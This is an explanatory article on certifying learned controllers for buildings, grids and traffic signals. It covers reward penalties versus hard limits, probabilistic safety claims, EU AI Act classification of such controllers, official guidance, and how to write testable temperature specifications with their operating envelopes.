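# Certifying Learned Controllers for Buildings, Power Grids and Transport

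## Learned controllers and the systems they run

A learned controller is software that operates physical equipment using a function that a computer worked out through trial and error, rather than rules and formulas that an engineer wrote. Researchers have trained such controllers to set temperatures in buildings, adjust voltages on power networks and time traffic signals. The function is called the policy, and it turns measurements into commands. The physical system it controls is called the plant, which could be a building with its heating and cooling equipment, a section of a power network or a road junction. Before a policy may run a plant, an operator has to decide that it is safe enough, sometimes with a regulator's agreement. That decision requires evidence about what the policy will command and how the plant will respond. Buildings are a good first example because the equipment is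 familiar and temperatures change slowly.

### From sensors to setpoints

Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) equipment works under several layers of control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers using the example of an air-handling unit at the British Columbia Institute of Technology that serves six classrooms and an office area. The bottom layer consists of sensors and actuators. The sensors measure air temperature, duct pressure, carbon dioxide and other quantities. The actuators are fans, dampers that mix outdoor air with returning air, and a valve that admits hot water to the heating coil.

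Local feedback loops connect the two. A loop compares one measurement with its target value, the setpoint, and moves an actuator to close the gap. The crudest loop is the on/off thermostat, under which a room typically swings by 1.1 °C or more. Most loops in buildings use proportional-integral control, which computes the command u from the error e (setpoint minus measurement):

u = u₀ + Kp · e + Ki · (e accumulated over time)

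With the proportional term alone, the room never quite reaches the setpoint. If a disturbance would move the room by Δ with the loop switched off, a proportional loop still leaves an error of Δ / (1 + K · Kp), where K is the number of degrees the room eventually gains per unit of command. With K · Kp = 8, a disturbance of 3 °C leaves the room 0.33 °C off target. The integral term removes this error because it keeps growing for as long as any error remains. But when Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a loop that stayed active through an eight-hour night shutdown, the integral term kept growing although the heating could not respond, and after the restart the room overshot its setpoint by more than 6 °C.

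The supervisory layer sits above the loops and chooses the setpoints. Often it is just a timetable, such as 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and about 15.6 °C otherwise.

A learned controller can attach at any of these levels. It can tune an existing loop, occasionally updating the gains Kp and Ki while the loop keeps moving the actuator. An engineer can then confine the gains to a range that keeps the loop stable. The controller can also replace the loop and command the actuators directly. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, did this in a house in Madrid, where the policy sets the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and opens or closes the valve of every underfloor circuit. Finally, the controller can choose setpoints and leave the loops alone, as Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in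 *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, did in an occupied house in Indiana. The thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints, so their software planned the heat pump's power, converted the plan into a temperature rounded to the nearest half degree, and relied on the manufacturer's control to reach it.

A setpoint is only a target, and the room's actual temperature depends on how the policy, the control loop beneath it and the building interact over time. An assessor therefore has to judge all three together as a closed loop, even though choosing setpoints requires the least from the installation and looks the mildest of these arrangements.

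### Training a policy, and the alternatives

Reinforcement learning is the method that produces the policy. At each time step the policy receives the state, meaning the measurements and forecasts that describe the plant at that moment, and returns an action, meaning a command. The plant moves to a new state, and a formula that the designer has written scores the result with a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of the sum

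G = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

in which γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained policies for a simulated eight-zone residential site in Morocco with γ = 0.99 and a step of ten minutes. Discomfort twelve hours ahead therefore weighed about half as much as discomfort now.

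Early in training the commands are close to random, which nobody would tolerate in an occupied building, so most training takes place in a simulator. Manjavacas and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulation model of the particular house, and trained on 200 simulated heating seasons with a decision every half hour. They added random variation to the weather and to the occupants' thermostat settings, then tested the finished policy in the house for a short period in March and April 2026. The team had to retrain because two of the simulator's sensor readings were unavailable in the real house. The simulated indoor humidity was also wrong because they had not modelled occupants who shower and leave the bathroom door open. A 2020 review by Wang and Hong, cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, found that only 11 per cent of the studies it examined had reached a real building.

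Many buildings run on fixed rules instead. One ventilation system opened its damper to 45 per cent when carbon dioxide was at or below 750 parts per million, to 70 per cent between 750 and 900, and fully above 900. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do. But it doesn't account for future conditions, and carbon dioxide in that building still rose briefly to 1,046 parts per million, above the Danish threshold of 1,000.

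At every step, model predictive control (MPC) estimates the current state of the plant, takes forecasts of weather and occupancy, and uses a mathematical model to search for the lowest-cost sequence of commands over the coming hours that respects the constraints. It applies the first command, then solves the problem again at the next step with fresh measurements. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared MPC with learned policies on one simulated house in Brussels. The MPC controller planned 24 hours ahead in 96 steps and needed about four seconds for each decision. A trained policy needed 22 microseconds, because the search had already taken place during about ten minutes of training on a graphics processor.

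Both are fast enough for a house that needs a command every 15 minutes. For approval, a more important difference is that an assessor can read the limits in an MPC problem but not in a trained neural network. The MPC limits still hold in the building only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate. The two methods can also overlap. The learned controller of Mulayim and colleagues solved an MPC problem at every step, and learned the parameters of its model and cost function from data.

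### Why a penalty is not a limit

Training works on a single score, so designers usually express comfort or safety as a deduction from it:

reward = −(energy) − w · (violation)

Here the violation is the number of degrees by which a room lies outside its permitted band, and w is a weight. The formula penalises violations but does not forbid them. Suppose that w is 1 per degree-hour, and that keeping a room at its lower limit of 18 °C through the coldest night of the year takes 40 more units of energy than letting it drop to 12 °C for five hours. The drop adds a penalty of 6 × 5 = 30, so a policy that lets the room go cold scores better by 10, and training favours it. Averaged over the year, the violation is about 0.003 °C, which is too small to cause concern.

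Liebeskind and colleagues tested twelve penalty weights on their simulated house. At the lowest weights, the best-scoring behaviour was not to heat at all, which produced 2,390 degree-hours of violation in a two-week winter test, an average of about 7 °C. At the highest weight, the learned policies produced 13 or 14 degree-hours, well below the 59 of an ordinary proportional-integral controller. Penalties can therefore work well in practice, but the protection they give depends on a weight whose effect nobody can predict.

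Whether a very large weight w prevents violations depends on the shape of the penalty. If s is the energy saved per degree of violation g, a squared penalty changes the cost by −s · g + w · g². This is smallest at g = s / (2w), which is above zero for every finite w. *CSPO*, a 2026 paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes more generally that smooth penalties typically match the true constraint only as the weight grows without limit. With a penalty of w · g, any w above s makes g = 0 the best choice, provided that the plant can achieve it. Control engineers call this an exact penalty. Liebeskind and colleagues used one in their strictest MPC and still recorded 4.3 degree-hours of violation, since a test could begin with the house outside its band and the plant had no cooling.

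A more formal approach takes the violation out of the reward and requires its expected total to stay within a budget d. This constrains only the average. With a budget of one degree-hour per winter, 99 faultless winters and one with 100 degree-hours would pass. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a constraint does not guarantee every individual run, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the same objection. For settings in which no violation is acceptable, *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for training towards zero violations instead of a tolerated frequency. Violations can persist even with a budget of zero. The Brussels study tried this with two algorithms that automatically raise the penalty weight while violations exceed the budget. The weight reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs, and average violations of 7.5 and 12.7 degree-hours remained.

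Averaging violations over zones can hide large ones in individual rooms, just as averaging over time can hide them in individual hours. Manjavacas and colleagues use the mean violation over all zones in their reward, so in a ten-zone house a shortfall of 2 °C in one zone would count the same as 0.2 °C in every zone. In their simulation, one bedroom fell up to 2 °C below its limit during the coldest months. At the Moroccan site, the policy that saved the most energy (27.6 per cent compared with a rule-based controller) had 10,713 degree-hours of violation in a year in the most crowded zone, compared with 4,513 in the median zone.

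A hard limit has to be enforced outside the reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated air-handling controller whose reward depends only on temperature. Separate logic overrides any command that would raise carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. No energy saving can outweigh this override, but how well it protects people depends on how accurately it predicts carbon dioxide levels.

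### Three claims called "safe"

The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts safety constraints into three levels: those a system is only encouraged to satisfy, those it satisfies with a stated probability, and those it is guaranteed to satisfy. A penalty belongs to the first and weakest level. What the constraint applies to matters just as much, and "safe" can refer to different claims that an operator should distinguish. The eight-zone site in Morocco can illustrate all of them. Comfort there means 20 to 26 °C in every zone, and the policy sends each zone a heating setpoint and a cooling setpoint.

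A bound on commands might limit heating setpoints to between 15 and 23 °C and cooling setpoints to between 23 and 30 °C. A few lines of software can enforce this whatever the network computes. Stricter bounds tie the command to the measurement. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) requires a setpoint below the room temperature when the room is too warm and above it when the room is too cold. Under this rule, a zone that is too warm at 28 °C would have to receive a setpoint below 28 °C. The controller would still satisfy the rule if the cooling unit had broken down and the zone kept heating up.

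A bound on plant states is a claim that the zones themselves stay between 20 and 26 °C. The acceptable states form the safe set, and the claim has to specify its operating envelope, the range of weather, loads, equipment conditions and sensor errors for which it holds. Nobody can establish the claim from the policy alone. Ziadi and colleagues report a certificate for it, meaning a mathematical argument that others can check, with a margin of 2.003 °C. In their simulated year, the certified policy had at least one zone outside the band in 15.4 per cent of time steps, compared with 46.6 per cent for the rule-based controller. If the certificate were sound and its assumptions covered that year, no zone would have left the band once all of them were inside it. The operator of such a site should therefore rely on the 15.4 per cent figure and regard the certificate as unproven.

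A bound on the probability of harm allows failures but limits how likely they are. It might require every zone to stay within its band for a whole day with a probability of at least 99 per cent. An and colleagues include a criterion of this type and let the building manager choose the threshold. Let N be the number of the day's 144 ten-minute steps at which some zone is outside its band, and call a day bad if this happens at all. Since N is at least 1 on a bad day, the probability of a bad day cannot exceed the expected value of N. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns humanoid and flying robots, turns this into a training constraint. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/144 to a total and each safe step subtracts δ/144, so the day's total is N − δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the probability of a bad day at or below δ. The result is exact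 only if later steps are not discounted. With δ = 0.01, the constraint still permits three or four bad days a year, of any severity. Leaving the comfort band is also only a proxy for harm, which depends on who is in the room and for how long.

The value of each claim depends on the system being controlled, and so does the legal classification. In an ordinary office, a bad command mostly reduces comfort and wastes energy, and people can open a window or go home. Hospital patients often cannot leave, and ventilation there also limits the spread of infection by holding some rooms at a different pressure from the corridor, so a temperature band covers only part of the possible harm. On a distribution network, the local lines that carry electricity to customers, a wrong voltage can damage appliances or trip protective equipment for a whole neighbourhood within seconds. Conflicting green lights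 at a road junction can kill just as quickly, but a bound on commands removes much of that risk. Independent equipment can block conflicting greens whatever the policy outputs, and the policy then mainly affects how long people wait.

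## Deciding which laws and reliability rules apply

The same trained policy can create heavy legal duties for one company and none for another. In the European Union, those duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. It applies to software that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence a physical environment. That description covers trained policies, but also a great deal of harmless software. *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, from the Florence School of Regulation, cites the European Commission's view that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

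The demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A controller can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a product, such as a machine, that other EU safety law already regulates.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, heating, gas or water. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a component meets the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14) if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component also qualifies if its malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, whatever the provider intended.

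The EU revised this definition in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the new text, whether a system has a safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose. According to Recital 7, in the explanatory preamble, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience have no safety function. Most suppliers of learned controllers would describe their products as serving these purposes.

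However, the definition still includes the failure test. Suppose a policy trained only to save energy can close every valve of a heating network in January. It has no safety function, but its malfunction could endanger thousands of people, so on a plain reading it is a safety component. The purpose of the change counts against this reading, since according to the same recital it is to keep the high-risk class from becoming too broad.

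The European Commission interprets "safety component" narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, about two months before the new definition took effect. The law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises the infrastructure chapter in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Under the draft, a safety component has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, for instance by detecting dangerous situations, limiting harm or supervising another protective system. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost do not qualify.

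The draft also counts an organisation as running critical infrastructure only if a national government has designated it as a provider of essential services under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. In electricity, the Florence School of Regulation lists generation, supply, network operation, storage and the pooling of many customers' demand among these services. A controller is high-risk only if the organisation using it has been designated, so the same voltage controller could be high-risk at one network company and not at its neighbour. An operator need not tell a supplier about its designation and can instead demand high-risk compliance in the purchase contract. Point 2 does not mention designation, so this condition rests on the Commission's interpretation.

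That interpretation could change. The European Commission says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act. On 12 November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to them as draft guidance. The Florence School expects the final version by the end of the year.

### What the Commission's examples cover

The Commission has also published short examples with reasons, in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. These are the ones closest to learned control:

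| System | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Limits possible harm to road users and vehicles |
| Analyses traffic data to improve flow | No | Does not directly trigger changes in traffic management |
| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Detects anomalies on the grid to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
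| Detects anomalies on the grid for a human operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Predicts maintenance needs of gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Robots that patrol a heating plant | No | Can detect problems but not intervene |

The two entries on grid anomalies could describe the same software. One covers a system that supports live decisions about critical functions, while the other covers a system whose output may be used to improve operations later. But the Commission also describes the second system, which is excluded, as an aid to decision-making, so the two are hard to tell apart. A provider has to settle which entry applies by writing down exactly what its system is for.

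The entry on imbalance forecasts is hard to reconcile with the failure test. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and lead to faults in the electricity supply, yet it excludes the system because the link is indirect.

None of the examples covers closed-loop control of heating or electricity, and the only heating example concerns the patrol robots. An operator therefore has to argue by analogy. The examples exclude systems mostly because they do not act on the plant or because something else keeps the plant safe. A learned controller does act on the plant, so its operator can argue for exclusion only by pointing to independent protection.

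The traffic examples suggest that even this may not be enough. The Commission places systems that adjust traffic lights in scope without asking whether separate equipment blocks conflicting green lights. For a related signal-control system, it mentions gridlock and obstructed ambulances, which such equipment would not prevent.

### Why the exceptions rarely help

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if the system does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider itself decides whether the system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning before the system enters the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the documented reasoning.

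A policy that commands equipment does none of these things. Detecting unusual patterns in grid measurements does not qualify either, because the exception covers patterns in decisions.

In its draft, the European Commission says that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by having an engineer approve every command. A system that makes a specific recommendation about the case at hand also does more than prepare for an assessment. An advisory controller that proposes a voltage setpoint would therefore not qualify for this exception, although its provider could still argue that it was never a safety component.

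The Commission would assess software split into modules as one system if the modules' joint output materially influences a decision in a high-risk use. This could apply, for example, where one module forecasts demand, another calculates a schedule and a third sends the setpoints.

### Three test cases

A policy that cools an office building is outside point 2, because cooling an office is not the supply of any listed service. A policy that cools a hospital ward would also be outside it, although a failure there could do far more harm, because the list is based on types of infrastructure and doesn't consider how vulnerable a building's occupants are. It is less clear whether a policy that cools a data centre is outside point 2, since critical digital infrastructure is on the list. The Commission counts a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk but gives no example about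 cooling.

District heating dispatch means choosing which boilers and heat pumps run and how hot the water is when it leaves the plant. This clearly belongs to the supply of heating. If a designated company trains a policy to do it at the lowest fuel cost, the policy has no safety function, and its classification depends on what happens when it fails. If a separate controller keeps the water above a minimum temperature and starts reserve boilers without the policy, the company can make the same argument that the Commission accepts for gas pipelines. It needs evidence that the backup is independent, including that it doesn't rely on the same sensors. Without such a backup, the company should assume that the policy is high-risk.

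Voltage control on a distribution network is the strongest candidate of the three. Its purpose is to keep voltage within limits that exist partly to protect equipment, so it may meet the purpose test as well as the failure test. The Commission already includes a system that only detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability, so it would be odd to be more lenient with a system that makes those decisions. Bayern Innovativ's trade-press article *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also describes AI for load distribution and grid stability as high-risk.

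A designated network company should plan for its voltage controller to be classed as high-risk, because the controller changes the grid directly. The company could argue that protective relays still disconnect faulty equipment, and that the Commission excluded imbalance forecasts despite their possible effect on stability. But a forecast affects the grid only through the people and companies who act on it.

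It is harder to decide which rules apply to large numbers of small controllers. One learned thermostat cannot disturb a power network, but a company that switches tens of thousands of heat pumps at once might. Such a company could be a designated entity, since pooling customers' demand is an essential service. According to the Florence School, stakeholders and researchers have often criticised the definition of a safety component as so narrow that it may exempt this kind of demand management.

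### Duties and dates

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops the system and either sells it or puts it into service. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. An operator that trains its own controller has both roles.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and records, run a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment. The operator needs suitable technical and organisational measures, qualified staff to supervise the system, and a process for reporting serious incidents and keeping records. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own conformity. According to the Omnibus, biometrics is the only Annex III use that outside assessment bodies currently deal with.

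These are duties to assess, reduce and document risk, and none of them requires a mathematical guarantee. A provider can use a certificate as part of the evidence, but may also rely on simulation and field tests if they support its claims.

Technical standards could eventually make this more concrete. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so a provider had no harmonised standard for showing that a policy is robust.

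The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as first planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed even if the standards are late. Providers and operators have already had to promote AI literacy among their staff since February 2025. Energy law, network security law and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive also apply already, whether or not a controller is high-risk.

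A controller in service before 2 December 2027 remains exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged design. McCann FitzGerald note that systems for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Those systems would include signal controllers that a city runs itself.

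For learned controllers, the difficult question is whether retraining counts as a significant change. The recital on this exemption refers to changes in design and does not mention retraining. Retraining can alter every command a controller gives without changing the program's structure. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption should record each retraining and test how much the commands have changed.

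The high-risk rules also do not determine who pays for damage. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, but the Florence School notes that a claim for damage to the electricity network itself may have to rely on national law.

### Controllers inside machines

A controller that is not on the Annex III list is still high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Where the product law allows the manufacturer to rely on harmonised standards instead of using an outside body, the manufacturer may still do so.

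For chillers, fans and similar equipment, the law to check is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. A policy that stops a chiller's compressor before it overheats dangerously has a safety function. If a separate switch protects the compressor and the policy only chooses the chilled-water temperature, being inside the machine does not give the policy a safety function. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts for this classification, even where the product law has a different one.

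Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These should apply by 2 August 2028. The change matters mainly to equipment manufacturers. The new requirements usually won't cover a building owner who adds separate software that sends setpoints to an existing chiller, as long as the chiller's own protection works without the software.

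### Reliability rules and guidance outside the EU

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. These become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Under these standards, the grid company is responsible for operating within its limits, whether an engineer, a conventional program or a learned policy chose the commands. The standards do not require a mathematical guarantee about the software. They also do not cover local distribution, which is mainly a matter for state regulators, so voltage control on a neighbourhood line normally falls outside them.

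NERC's 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence states that human operators should have the final input. A white paper is not binding, and how an operator could follow this advice depends on how quickly the plant must be controlled. An engineer can review a heating schedule that changes every half hour. When voltage commands arrive every few seconds, nobody can approve each one, so the operator's final input can only be limits set in advance and the ability to switch the controller off.

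The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The advice is voluntary and intended for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, but it would suit an office building just as well.

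They recommend testing the controller first on purpose-built infrastructure and then on realistic systems that are not in live use. This can include hardware in the loop, where real control devices run against a simulated plant. The controller should enter live operation for further tests only after these stages. In the Madrid heat pump project, a test with the actual devices could have revealed the missing sensor readings earlier.

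The agencies advise operators to log the AI system's inputs and outputs and to define safe behaviour for it. They recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Under EU law, human involvement cannot lower a system's classification, but the agencies treat it as one of the main protections. They also warn that operators who rely on automation may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, which would weaken this protection when it is needed.

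CISA and its partners want an AI system to fail without disrupting critical operations. Staff need a procedure for bypassing or replacing it, and the plant's existing safety procedures have to cover the new ways it can fail. The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. They do not ask for a mathematical proof that the controller will stay within those thresholds. They also suggest no values, so the operator has to decide which temperature or voltage is unacceptable, where to measure it, and how long the plant may exceed it.

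## Writing down what must never happen, and under what conditions

Besides deciding which temperature is unacceptable, an operator needs a statement that somebody else can test. Such a statement has four parts: the safe set, the operating envelope, a time horizon that fixes how long the claim lasts, and a commitment either to "always" or to a stated probability. For a room in summer, the result might read:

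> If the room starts at or below 28 °C, the outdoor temperature stays at or below 38 °C, people and appliances give off at most 3 kW of heat, and the cooling unit delivers its rated output, then the room stays at or below 28 °C at all times.

A probability of staying safe means little without a time horizon. An and colleagues estimated a 94.6 per cent probability that their policy for a simulated building in Pittsburgh would keep a zone within its comfort range, checking one 15-minute step at a time. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That is true if no state ever fails, because the zone then stays in range at every step, but it isn't true for a figure like 94.6 per cent. If each step failed independently, the chance of staying in range through the 40 steps of a ten-hour day would be 0.946⁴⁰, or about 11 per cent. Real failures tend to cluster,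 so the true chance would probably be higher, but the single-step figure isn't enough to calculate it.

### Comfort, health and equipment limits

Comfort standards predict how many people will be dissatisfied. The international standard ISO 7730 gives a range of about 20 to 26 °C, and An and colleagues used 20 to 23.5 °C in winter and 23 to 26 °C in summer. Since some dissatisfaction is normal, a limit on how often the temperature leaves the range suits comfort well. Designing Buildings' *Maximum and minimum workplace temperatures* gives a 2006 criterion from the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers, a British professional body, by which a workplace overheats if it exceeds 28 °C for more than 1 per cent of occupied hours, or 25 °C for more than 5 per cent. In an office with 2,500 occupied hours a year, the 28 °C test allows 25 hours above the threshold, with no limit on how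 hot those hours get or how many fall in the same week.

Health limits need a stricter form. The World Health Organization's *WHO Housing and Health Guidelines* (2018) propose a minimum indoor temperature of 18 °C for the general population in countries with temperate or colder climates. Older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need a higher minimum. The guidelines state that the evidence cannot establish the exact temperature at which harm begins, but they state with high certainty that warming cold homes improves health.

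The evidence on indoor heat is weaker. The World Health Organization set no maximum in 2018, because its review found no study directly linking indoor temperature to the outcomes WHO considered most important, such as death and heatstroke. Health Canada's *Guidance on upper indoor temperature limits* (2026) recommends at most 26 °C, day and night, to protect people aged 60 and over. It also describes 31 °C as a critical threshold above which health effects increase dramatically.

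Part of the support for 26 °C comes from an experiment in which 16 people aged 66 to 78 spent eight hours at each of 22, 26, 31 and 36 °C. Their core temperature and the strain on their hearts hardly changed at 22 and 26 °C but rose at 31 and 36 °C. The participants were healthy and active, so frail people may need a limit below 26 °C. The experiment also didn't test temperatures between 26 and 31 °C. Health Canada acknowledges that the effects in this range are less well defined, but advises avoiding it where possible, especially overnight and on consecutive days.

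Other official limits fall inside that gap. The California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) propose 82 °F (27.8 °C) for homes, a limit meant to protect most elderly people too. Researchers interviewed in Drexel University's *Q+A* (2025) point out that thresholds also differ by outcome and place: 22 °C for sleep and brain function in a Boston study, 24 °C for self-rated health in Australia and 26 °C for cardiovascular events in New York. Participants in the expert workshop behind *Physiological Considerations for Maximum Indoor Temperatures* considered a single fixed temperature unsuitable and suggested graded risk categories.

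A proof still needs a definite number, even though the science is uncertain. The operator can deal with this by setting several limits, for example alerting staff above 26 °C, guaranteeing that rooms never exceed 28 °C, and moving people out before a room reaches 31 °C. In a home for older people, the guaranteed limit should be 26 °C if the plant can hold it.

Equipment limits fall into two groups, and the first guards against sudden damage. Water expands as it freezes and can split a heating coil, and refrigerant pressure rises with the outdoor temperature and can become high enough to damage a compressor. These limits should have a hard guarantee, which manufacturers usually provide through switches that stop the equipment independently of the software. But if a pressure switch stops a compressor during a heat wave, occupants lose cooling, so the specification should also keep the controller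 away from the conditions that trip the switch.

Other limits concern gradual wear. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that an on/off controller has to switch more often to hold the temperature within a narrower band. Frequent switching wears out equipment, but one extra start does little harm, so a daily limit on starts is enough. Many compressors also need a minimum rest after stopping. Software can enforce this rest exactly, because the rule depends only on the commands and a clock.

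### How much heat the plant can remove

A hard limit on temperature is worth writing down only if the plant can meet it. The running example is a zone with invented numbers. Its heat capacity C is 2 kWh/K, so 2 kWh of surplus heat warms it by one degree. Its heat loss coefficient U is 0.25 kW/K, so 0.25 kW flows in for every degree the outdoor air is warmer than the zone. People and appliances add internal gains G of 3 kW. The cooling unit can remove up to 6 kW when it is 35 °C outdoors, and this capacity falls linearly to 5.2 kW at 42 °C. The temperature limit is 28 °C.

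The heat balance is

C · dT/dt = U · (T_out − T) + G − Q

where T is the zone temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and Q the heat that the cooling unit removes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give an equation of the same form with an extra term for sunlight, which the example leaves out.

To hold the zone at 28 °C, the unit must remove heat as fast as it arrives:

heat arriving = 0.25 · (T_out − 28) + 3

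most the unit can remove = 6 − (0.8 / 7) · (T_out − 35)

At 35 °C outdoors, a zone at 28 °C gains 4.75 kW of heat and the unit can remove 6 kW, which leaves 1.25 kW to spare. Each further degree outdoors adds 0.25 kW of heat and cuts capacity by about 0.114 kW, so the spare capacity shrinks by 0.364 kW per degree. It runs out after 1.25 / 0.364 = 3.4 degrees, at about 38.4 °C outdoors. Above that, the zone warms up even with the unit at full power.

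No controller can raise this ceiling, because none can do more than run the cooling at full power. A controller can only delay the violation, by cooling the zone beforehand. If the zone starts at 26 °C and it is 40 °C outdoors, full cooling keeps it at or below 28 °C for about five hours. The claim "below 28 °C for the next four hours" would then be true, but "below 28 °C at all times" would be false. The shortfall is larger when it is 42 °C outdoors.

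The ceiling also depends on the rest of the envelope:

| Change to the example | Highest outdoor temperature at which the zone can stay within its limit indefinitely |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4 °C |
| Limit of 26 °C instead of 28 °C | 37.1 °C |
| Internal gains of 3.5 kW instead of 3 kW | 37.1 °C |
| Cooling capacity 10 per cent lower throughout | 36.8 °C |
| Higher gains and lower capacity together | 35.4 °C |

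A few extra people and a dirty cooling unit could thus lower the ceiling by three degrees. Sensor error affects how early the controller must act, but not the ceiling itself. If the thermometer may read 0.5 °C too low, full cooling has to begin at a reading of 27.5 °C or below. Equipment limits can require a margin too. Suppose the compressor has to stay off for five minutes after each stop. At 35 °C outdoors, the zone warms by 0.2 °C in that time, so if the compressor stops at 27.9 °C, the zone will exceed its limit.

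The certificate should therefore state the operating envelope. A guarantee of 28 °C with no stated outdoor temperature is false for this zone under any policy. If the guarantee applies only up to 38 °C outdoors, it could be true, and the operator can compare that limit with a weather forecast.

### Specifications that are correct but wrong

A controller can meet its specification and still expose people to harm if the specification leaves out something that matters. A policy trained to save energy is likely to exploit such an omission.

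Averages are as misleading in a limit as in a reward. A limit of 28 °C on the mean would allow four rooms at 25, 25, 25 and 33 °C, so the limit should apply to the hottest room. A limit that covers only some rooms can also miss a hot one. Global News' *Hamilton to pilot bylaw to protect downtown renters from extreme indoor heat* describes a pilot that will require landlords in one part of Hamilton, Canada, to keep at least one room in each unit below 26 °C. That gives tenants a place to cool down, but a controller could meet the rule and still leave the bedroom at 32 °C.

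Applying the limit only during occupied hours creates a different gap. An and colleagues define their safe set for those hours only, and their reward gives comfort no weight when the building is empty. In an office, this saves energy at little risk if the occupancy data are right. But suppose the timetable marks the example zone as empty while people are still working there. With the cooling off and 28 °C outdoors, the zone can warm from 28 °C to 32.7 °C in four hours without the controller breaking any rule. In homes, the limit matters most at night. Health Canada warns that rooms often stay hot then, even after the outdoor air has cooled.

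A seasonal limit has the same weakness. Kingston, Ontario, requires apartments that already have air conditioning to stay at or below 26 °C from June to September, according to Global News' *Ontario needs maximum temperature bylaws as extreme heat settles in*. The rule doesn't cover a hot spell in late May, although the World Health Organization notes that early heat waves kill more people because they haven't had time to adapt.

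Humidity is easy to miss because most thermostats ignore it. Sweat cools the body only if it evaporates, so the same air temperature is more dangerous in damp air. Health Canada left humidity out of its limit for lack of evidence, and its main experiment kept relative humidity at 45 per cent throughout. The Canadian Humidex scale gives an idea of the difference:

Humidex = T + (5/9) · (e − 10)

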